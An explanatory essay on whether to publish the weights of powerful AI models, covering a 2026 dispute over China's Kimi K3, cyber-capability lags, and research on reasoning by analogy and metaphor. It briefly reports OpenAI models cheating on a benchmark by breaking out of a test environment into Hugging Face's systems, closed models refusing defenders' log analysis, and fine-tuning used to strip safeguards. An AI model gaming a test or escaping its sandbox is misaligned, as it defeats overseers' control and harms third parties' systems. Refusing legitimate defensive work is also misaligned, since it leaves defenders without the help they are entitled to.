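# How analogies shape decisions about releasing powerful AI models

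## What is being decided when a powerful AI model is released?

When a company finishes training an AI model, it has to decide who may use the model and on what terms. It can keep the model to itself, run it as a paid service, or publish it for anyone to download. A central dispute in AI policy is whether companies should publish the most capable models. People on every side of it reason by analogy, comparing AI models with open-source software, encryption, guns, nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. Someone who accepts one of these comparisons tends to accept the policy that goes with it, often before looking at what the model can do or what its release would change.

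### Weights and the range of release

The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts contributed to. Copying one costs almost nothing. The weights of Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the center of the July 2026 dispute, fit on one ordinary hard drive. There are 2.8 trillion of them, and they take up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

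An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but this usually overstates how much the developer has published. Most developers withhold the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplies the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Licenses can also add conditions. The license for Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name.

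Release options range from full secrecy to free download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, download, and fully open. With hosted access, people type into an app or website and see only the answers. An API, an interface through which one program calls another, lets other companies build the model into their own products. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API (train it further on the customers' own examples) without giving them the weights.

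A developer can also give access only to vetted users, such as outside auditors, or to progressively larger groups while it watches for problems. The researcher Toby Shevlane proposed a general approach called "structured access", in which the developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it, this lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

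A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own leading models, so the warning comes partly from a developer with a stake in openness.

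### What publication changes

Once a model's weights are on the internet, nobody can withdraw them. Sites where developers post models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person will find a copy that somebody else saved or reposted. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, or switch the model off, while the publisher of an open one can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it.

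Governments also lose a means of control when people can copy a model to their own machines. US export controls require a license to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the summer of 2026, they forced Anthropic to take its closed models Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks after a disagreement over a security vulnerability, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The controls could not have shut down copies that people already had on their own machines.

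Publishing a model's weights also prevents the developer from seeing how people use the model. A company that runs a model as a service can scan requests for signs of abuse, ban accounts, and keep records that help investigators. It can also mark the output so that others can recognize it as machine-made. These measures depend on requests passing through the company's computers, which doesn't happen when people run the weights on their own hardware.

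Developers also build safeguards into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests, but the effects of that training are in the weights, which anyone with a copy can alter. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals or add harmful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable safeguards. It offers no complete technical fix, because enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and protective techniques can only make doing so harder. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards.

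A more promising defense is for the developer to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less harmful knowledge for anyone to unlock. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite found this ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defenses added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

The size of the best models limits misuse somewhat. Running them at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, and Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from the largest ones to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. But users can rent access to a model instead of owning the hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, puts the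 cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $46 with one leading open-weight model and $1.19 with another, based on the model makers' advertised prices. A company that rents out a model can monitor for abuse just as the developer of a closed model can, so low prices help attackers most when the company doesn't do so.

Attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate, and anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards entirely. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025.

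### What openness offers

The most obvious attraction of open-weight models is price. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on cyber tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For an older pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A downloaded model is also a stable base to build on, because no supplier can change or withdraw it.

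Some research on how models work internally also requires direct access to the weights, and AISI depends on open weights for part of its safety research. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone else. Small language communities can adapt one to a language that a large company may never support.

Broader arguments for releasing weights concern competition and power. Customers who can run a model themselves are harder to lock in, and new companies can build products without first paying for a frontier training run. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread the capacity to develop, examine and govern AI beyond a few rich countries and companies. How far that capacity spreads depends on how much the developer shares, since weights alone let outsiders test and adapt a model but not reproduce its training.

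Supporters of openness also claim that it benefits security. They gained an example in July 2026, when OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models it could run itself. The case is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will do this work, but weaker evidence for publishing weights, since a closed developer could instead give vetted defenders a version that does not refuse them.

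The dispute over release is about the most capable models, since few people object to releasing models without dangerous abilities. Much of it depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing models and tools.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous skill, cyberattack. Its researchers matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. The strongest open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It did as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven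 months before GLM-5.2.

AISI therefore puts the lag between open models and the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The long simulation is closer to a real attack than the short tasks, though it has no active defenders. AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such simulations than short tasks, and because it cannot tell from where a model stalls whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

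A later estimate of the gap is no shorter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, on a separate index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again.

The best open models are closer to the best closed models in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months from January 2026. The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend a good deal on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew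 by one day every day because no stronger open model replaced it. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer.

### The dispute of July 2026

US officials had discussed limits on Chinese models well before Kimi K3 appeared. In 2025 they considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access to the companies' models without a license. They also considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who worried that these plans would hurt innovation blocked them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that by July 15, 2026, there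 had been rumors of a new move for weeks.

The next day the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service and promised to publish the weights by July 27. The model was cheap, and Moonshot presented it as comparable to the best American models. On July 20 Axios reported that the Trump administration was showing signs it could ban cutting-edge Chinese models.

Later that week Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for such cases. Both complaints concerned theft, and the administration continued to defend open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

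On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a first test of the model's cyber abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The results put the model well short of the frontier but showed that it could threaten a small, badly defended network.

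The industry answered on Friday, July 24, with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers control. They also drew on the history of open-source software to argue that openness can make AI more secure. They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not.

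Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on Monday, July 27, the day Moonshot posted the weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would miss the real threats, since legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and named biology, where a defense can take years, as the likely exception.

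Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect that business, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been the goal. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they don't determine whether the claims are true.

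No ban followed. The administration had considered imposing sanctions, creating a blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, but it backed off after the protests, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

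The participants were partly arguing about different decisions. Officials were considering whether to let American companies use a Chinese model. The signatories were defending the publication of weights, and Amodei was asking what tests a model should pass before release. A ban on American use would have left Kimi K3's weights in circulation everywhere else, and pre-release testing doesn't help with a model that is already out.

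### Five comparisons and their users

The familiar cases people cite also bear on different decisions. The signatories of the July letter cited open-source software to defend publication. People have also applied the encryption comparison to hardware. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against proposals to require kill switches in AI chips by citing the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption with a built-in back door.

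Comparisons with guns are among a broader set of analogies to weapons on open sale. In 2023 The New York Times reported that Moussa Doumbouya, a Stanford University researcher, had likened publicly distributing a chatbot that colleagues had built on a Meta model to making grenades available in a grocery store.

People often use nuclear comparisons to argue for restriction, but in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) uses one to support sharing. Hedlin argues that by sharing with China methods for making open-weight models safer, the United States would repeat what it did when it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The comparison with dangerous biological research goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and pointed to debates in biotechnology about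 responsible publication.

| Comparison | One user | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Nvidia and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter | No ban or premature restrictions on open-weight models |
| Encryption | David Reber of Nvidia, 2025 | No mandatory back doors or kill switches in AI chips |
| Guns and other small arms | Moussa Doumbouya of Stanford, 2023 | Keeping a model with weak safeguards away from the general public |
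| Nuclear technology | Hedlin, 2026 | American investment in safer open-weight models, and sharing the safety methods with China |
| Dangerous pathogens | OpenAI, 2019 | Holding back the full model and releasing it in stages |

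## When does an analogy support a conclusion?

All five comparisons have the same form. Someone points out that AI models resemble a familiar case and concludes that the outcome will be the same, or that a policy that suited the familiar case will suit AI models too. Such arguments range from good to worthless, depending on whether the resemblances include whatever produced the outcome in the familiar case. The number of resemblances is a poor guide to an argument's quality.

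### The form of the argument

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the new case the target. The argument is that the source has features F and outcome P, and the target also has F, so the target probably has P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes a successful example from pharmacology. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine, like morphine, might relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. Here F is the curled tail (along with a similar chemical structure) and P is pain relief.

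In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid's list of similarities is longer than Schaumann's, but his argument is much weaker, since a planet can have everything on the list and still be lifeless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many similarities and differences have nothing to do with an analogy's conclusion. It therefore rejects scoring an analogy by adding a point for each similarity and subtracting one for each difference, and it adds that nobody has found a general rule to replace this one. Philosophers and psychologists have had more success describing which similarities count.

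### Which similarities count

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of the two cases in an analogy into three groups, using terms that went back to John Maynard Keynes. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are people on the moon. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, such as the spherical shape of both Earth and the moon. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as Earth having an atmosphere and the moon having none. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source (Earth) that may or may not hold in the target (the moon), such as the presence of people.

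Hesse also required a causal link, within the source, between the shared features and the outcome. The earth's roundness does not keep anyone alive, so the moon's roundness is no evidence that it is inhabited. The moon's lack of air ruins the argument because people need air to live. In the dispute over AI models, an important item in the neutral analogy is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. People who cite a familiar case often assume that its answer also holds for AI models, which is what they need to find out.

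In *Structure-Mapping*, a paper on how people interpret analogies, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) distinguished the attributes of single objects from the relations between objects. When someone compares a battery to a reservoir, they mean that both store energy and release it to power something else, not that both are cylindrical.

People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When told that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, as the sun is more massive than a planet, but not that the nucleus is hotter. Heat does not help explain why planets orbit the sun. Gentner calls a comparison based only on shared attributes a "mere appearance" match.

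Appearance still strongly influences which comparisons people think of. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case by comparing it to something else. The researchers had written scenarios with the same underlying structure as popular films the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When a scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of participants used the film in their argument, compared with only 30 percent when it did not. Experts in a field are better at recalling cases that share only the structure. An AI model is a file that people download from the same kinds of sites as computer code, so software is an easy comparison to think of, whether or not it is sound.

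However, an argument from analogy can be weak even when the two cases share structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some scientists take as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does. Yet the analogy supports life on ancient Mars more strongly, because the cold that present-day Mars shares with Antarctica makes life less likely.

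The philosopher Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, starts from the link between the shared features (F) and the outcome (P) rather than from overall likeness. He sets two conditions. The first, which he calls the prior association, is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome. The second, which he calls the potential for generalization, is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

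An analogy can support a conclusion even if no one fully understands how the shared properties are connected to the predicted one. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as the color of its light and its ability to melt metal. Metal points attracted electricity in the laboratory, so Franklin guessed that they would attract lightning too. He could not say how the twelve properties were connected to this attraction, but they occurred with it reliably enough to make the guess worth testing, and he called for an experiment.

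### A test in four steps

These ideas yield a test for any analogy about releasing AI models:

1. Name the outcome that the argument transfers from the source to the target.
2. Name the mechanism that produced this outcome in the source.
3. Check whether the target has the same mechanism.
4. Look for a difference that would block it.

Many comparisons can't support a conclusion because they don't specify an outcome. "AI is like nuclear weapons" could mean that AI might kill millions of people, that rival states will race to build it, or that inspectors could keep it from spreading. Each claim depends on a different mechanism, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

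The mechanism behind an outcome is hard to identify when an analogy relies on a historical episode. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and some of their authors raise this problem. A treaty or law may have come before a good result without causing it, and nobody can rerun history without that policy to check.

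Judges illustrate the fourth step when they extend past decisions to new cases by analogy. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a defective crane that injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The manufacturer's duty depended partly on the victim having no chance to inspect the product, so the principle didn't cover the crane, even though a crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does.

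### Recalling a drug and recalling a model

Suppose someone argues that developers can safely publish a model before they know all its dangers. Drug companies recall medicines that turn out to be faulty, the argument goes, and AI developers could do the same with their models.

People who compare AI models to drugs infer that harm from a model would mostly stop soon after its maker discovers a fault. This happens with drugs for three reasons. The maker controls the supply and can stop shipping. Packages carry lot numbers and sellers keep records, so the maker can trace a faulty batch to the pharmacies that received it. Finally, patients use up any tablets the recall misses, or the tablets expire.

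The argument holds for a model that people can use only through the developer's own service. The developer can cut off access at once and trace use through customer accounts, and customers have no copies of their own. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in the summer of 2026 showed that a company can take even leading models out of use this way. A recall can't undo what people have already done with the model, just as a drug recall can't help a patient who has already swallowed the tablet. The main difference that could stop a recall from working is that the model's weights could be stolen, which would put a copy outside the developer's control.

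For downloaded weights, the same argument fails on all three counts. Anyone with a copy can supply others, so the developer no longer controls the supply. Nobody keeps a list of who has the model, and altered versions circulate under new names. Running a model doesn't use it up, and the file has no expiry date. A published model's version number is a "mere appearance" match for a lot number, which helps with a recall only because distributors record where each lot went.

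A partial recall may be possible, because many people use open-weight models through companies that rent out access to them. Those companies could withdraw a dangerous model, which would cut off customers who don't have the hardware to run it themselves. These customers could be most of the users of the largest models. Withdrawal would not stop a well-funded group with its own computers, or a hosting company that refused to cooperate, so how well a recall works depends on which users the developer is worried about.

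Because the comparison fails, developers cannot argue that publishing weights is safe on the grounds that they could correct a mistake afterwards. This does not prove that they should keep their weights private. Someone who favors publication can still argue that the model has no dangerous abilities or that similar models are already available. They need evidence for either claim before release, because the developer cannot act on it afterwards.

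### Seven features for comparing releases

The recall argument depended on a few properties of the thing released, such as whether holders can copy it. Seven such properties matter in arguments about release, and they allow comparisons between AI models and very different sources of analogy.

| Feature | Question to ask about both cases | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | How much does it cost someone who has one to make another? | Whether controlling the original supplier controls the supply |
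| Possibility of recall | Can anyone take it back or disable it after release? | Whether a mistake is permanent |
| Scarce inputs | Does making or using it require something that few suppliers have? | Whether there is a chokepoint, a place where someone can control access |
| Available substitutes | What could people use instead? | The marginal risk of a release, and how much a restriction would achieve |
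| Offense-defense balance | Does wider access help attackers or defenders more, and how soon? | Whether openness makes people safer |
| Breadth of ordinary use | How many people use it for harmless purposes, and how much do they gain? | What a restriction would cost |
| Visibility of possession or use | Can outsiders tell who has it or what they are doing with it? | Whether anyone can enforce a rule |

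An analogy can match on six of the seven features and still fail if its mechanism depends on the seventh, so counting matches is not enough to judge it. The drug comparison depended on copying, recall and visibility, so it would have been no stronger if medicines and AI models had served the same number of people.

An AI model may share a feature with the technology it is compared to at only some stages of its life. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. The contrast holds for copying, but training a leading model is still very expensive, and so is running one of the largest at full capacity. A comparison that relies on scarce inputs should therefore specify whether they are needed to train, copy or run the model. Control over chips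 might slow the training of new models without preventing anyone from copying an old one.

A scarce input, such as advanced chips, can still be hard to find once someone has it, so visibility needs a separate check. Some researchers want governments to control these chips much as they control the materials for nuclear bombs. Hatz reports that proponents acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

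The offense-defense balance, or whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more, is the feature of an analogy that people most often carry over to AI without checking. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, describes how two of them have shaped arguments about publishing models. One treats AI as an open science, in which researchers should share what they find. The other treats it as a branch of computer security, where publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers because the software maker can usually fix it and send out an update. The survey warns that AI may exploit weaknesses in society that are much harder to fix, or that nobody can fix. For instance, if a model makes fraud more convincing, a software update can't make every potential victim more suspicious.

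The availability of substitutes changes quickly. A release that adds a dangerous ability in March may add almost nothing in September if other developers have published similar models in between. In cyberattack capability, open models lag closed ones by a few months. Restrictions that made sense when nobody else offered a capability may achieve little a year later. An assessment of marginal risk therefore needs a date, and so does any analogy that depends on one.

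A model's range of uses affects how much people lose when it is withheld, though not how dangerous it is. A rule against publishing weights would restrict criminals, but also hospitals that want to run a model on their own computers to keep data confidential. Someone who compares models with a product that has few harmless uses ignores what those legitimate users would lose.

### Is AI too new for analogies?

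In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that people don't understand it well enough to make confident predictions from comparisons. He distrusts articles that compare AI to something else and conclude either that it is nothing new or that it will certainly cause some outcome. Such comparisons can mislead general readers, who are unlikely to notice where the likeness ends.

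The *Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a related case against what it calls the "analogy trap". It argues that policies based on comparisons with tools fail because AI systems also act as participants in society and produce results that nobody can fully predict or trace to one person. This difference may be serious, but whether it matters depends on the argument. It could undermine a rule that holds the user responsible for everything a tool does, but it doesn't affect whether a developer can withdraw published weights, which depends on who has copies.

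Barak does still use analogies in teaching and research, and he calls them valuable "intuition pumps." He has argued, for example, that human learning is a better model for how AI systems learn than ordinary statistics is. If so, training a system on easy material before hard material, as schools do with children, should help a great deal. Barak says he has not yet seen a convincing demonstration that it does. The analogy led to a specific prediction he could check, and he did not keep believing it just because he liked the analogy. He also accepts that a single aspect of AI may be like something else, and the seven features are meant to isolate claims of this kind.

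An analogy can also be useful because it fails. Hatz finds that many researchers study nuclear history without expecting to copy its institutions. Some borrow concepts from it, and others look for policies that would not work for AI and try to explain why. Several of them, for instance, have turned to controls on chips because software is hard to inspect. The drug comparison is useful in the same way, since asking why downloaded weights can't be recalled as drugs can shows what a recall requires that published models lack.

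The philosopher of science John Norton raises a more radical doubt. He holds that only facts about the particular case make an analogy good, and in *The Material Theory of Induction* he points out that even analogies with a plausible causal link have failed. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must too, and they called this medium the ether. The inference looked strong until Einstein's theory of relativity undercut it. On Norton's view, advice to avoid weak analogies would not have helped those physicists, because only further discoveries about light could show that this one was weak.

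Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule but replies that people often reason by analogy while still looking for the fact that would justify the inference. The analogy helps them decide which conjectures are worth exploring. Schaumann's mice gave him a reason to test meperidine for pain relief, but doctors could rely on the drug only after the tests. Likewise, a comparison between AI models and an older technology can justify an investigation well before it can justify a law.

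## Do analogies change what people and governments decide?

An unsound analogy does little harm if people use it only to defend a choice they have already made, but more if it leads them to one they would otherwise have rejected. Psychologists can test whether analogies change decisions by giving two groups the same facts with different analogies. But little depends on participants' answers in a laboratory, so records of real government decisions matter too, though they rarely show what officials would have done without the analogy.

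### Reminders of past wars

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich ran an early test of this kind, published as *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). Students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbor, and they said how the United States should respond. One version had incidental reminders of World War II, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another had reminders of the Vietnam War, with refugees fleeing in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war. Students who read the World War II version favored a more forceful response. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to World War II than the other students did, which suggests that they had not noticed the influence.

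The same reminder can also push different people in different directions. In another laboratory experiment, some participants read a passage about the slaughter of World War I and others read about Allied weakness before World War II. They then chose a series of moves in a dispute between two fictional countries. Both passages made participants with dominant personalities more hostile and those with submissive personalities less hostile, even though people often take World War I as a warning against escalation and World War II as a warning against giving in.

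### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments use metaphors, which are compressed analogies that leave the listener to work out what follows. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two California universities a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions.

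The students wrote down what Addison should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools or less poverty. In the beast group, 74 percent favored enforcement, compared with 56 percent in the virus group. When asked which part of the paragraph had influenced them most, only 15 students pointed to the metaphor. Most pointed to the statistics, which were the same in both versions.

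In further online experiments with American adults, changing one word in the report's first sentence was enough to shift opinion. When crime was called a "beast", 71 percent favored enforcement, compared with 54 percent when it was called a "virus". The words had no effect when participants merely gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so associating the words with hunting or medicine does not explain the result. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. For example, readers picturing an animal attack understand "defense systems have weakened" differently from readers picturing an infection.

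The metaphor also changed what people wanted to find out. In one experiment, 178 participants chose one area to investigate before recommending anything. Forty percent of those who had read about crime as a beast chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who had read about it as a virus. If officials behave the same way, an analogy could influence policy by affecting which studies they commission. For example, officials who think of an AI model as a weapon might study who could misuse it but not who would lose out if it weren't released.

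In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), the metaphor still influenced participants' choices when they could compare several solutions and pick the best.

### A failed replication and a reply

The 2011 experiments compared describing crime as a beast with describing it as a virus, but they had no version without a metaphor, so they could not show how either description compared with plain language. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without other words that might reinforce the metaphor, such as "ravaging". In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's opinions both before and after reading.

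The metaphor had no effect in any of the four experiments. The first three had 253, 259 and 252 participants, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so Steen and colleagues recruited 1,026 for the last one. They scored answers from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement). The average was 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was called a problem. The beast metaphor was expected to produce the most support for enforcement but produced the least, though the differences were trivial. Reading about crime did shift opinion toward enforcement, whatever the wording. In the American experiment that measured opinion twice, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

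In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) blamed one of the five answers participants could choose, which was to develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach. Both teams had counted this answer as enforcement, which matched a small 2011 survey, but the 242 people Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked in 2014 rated it closer to reform.

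The two researchers then combined data from the largest of the failed experiments with a new one of their own. Under the old classification, people who read about a virus seemed more inclined to choose enforcement, the reverse of the original finding. Under the new one, 34.0 percent of those who read about a beast chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of those who read about a virus. The 2014 survey is a fair reason for reclassifying the answer, but the result is fragile because its direction depends on how that single answer is classified.

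Their last experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed answer. Its 521 participants chose between more street patrols and better education. Among those who had read about a beast, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who had read about a virus. The metaphor still had an effect, but it was less than half the original size. In 2011 the metaphor had made more difference than political party, but in this experiment Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors.

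### How much persuasion an analogy adds

Researchers have since pooled 91 experiments on metaphor in political messages, with 34,783 participants. On average, metaphorical messages moved people 0.11 standard deviations further in the intended direction than plain ones, which is a small effect. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of people who read the metaphor would end up further in that direction than the average reader of the plain version, compared with 50 percent if the metaphor made no difference. Experiments published in journals tended to find larger effects than those reported elsewhere, mostly in dissertations and conference papers. If journals favor striking results, the true average may be lower.

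Within that average, metaphorical ideas had a larger effect than metaphorical words. The effect was 0.04 when experimenters changed only some of the wording, and 0.22 when they built the whole message around a comparison, for instance by covering an election as a contest of military strategy. Part of the larger effect may come from added content, since an article about campaign tactics also gives readers different information. Calling the release of a model "proliferation" therefore seems unlikely to have much effect by itself, but an argument that develops the nuclear comparison at length could have more.

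Fully stated analogies are closer to what participants in the AI debate use. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested them in three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Respondents read about a president's foreign policy decision, and in some versions the president justified it by comparing the situation to a past event. Agreement that the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the analogy than without one. The analogy worked better than an appeal to the president's intuition but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as the advice of experts. When both sides of a dispute offer an analogy, as they do over open-weight models, the effects may partly cancel out.

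Some analogies persuade only people who were already sympathetic. Blair and colleagues cite research from Chile by Thaler, Mueller and Mosinger, who compared police brutality there to repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. The comparison increased support for police reform only among groups already inclined to favor it, such as people on the left.

### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors, including tool, brain, god and thief, and used a language model to measure how warm, competent and humanlike each answer made AI sound. Together these measures accounted for 21 percent of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18 percent of the variation in their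 willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less.

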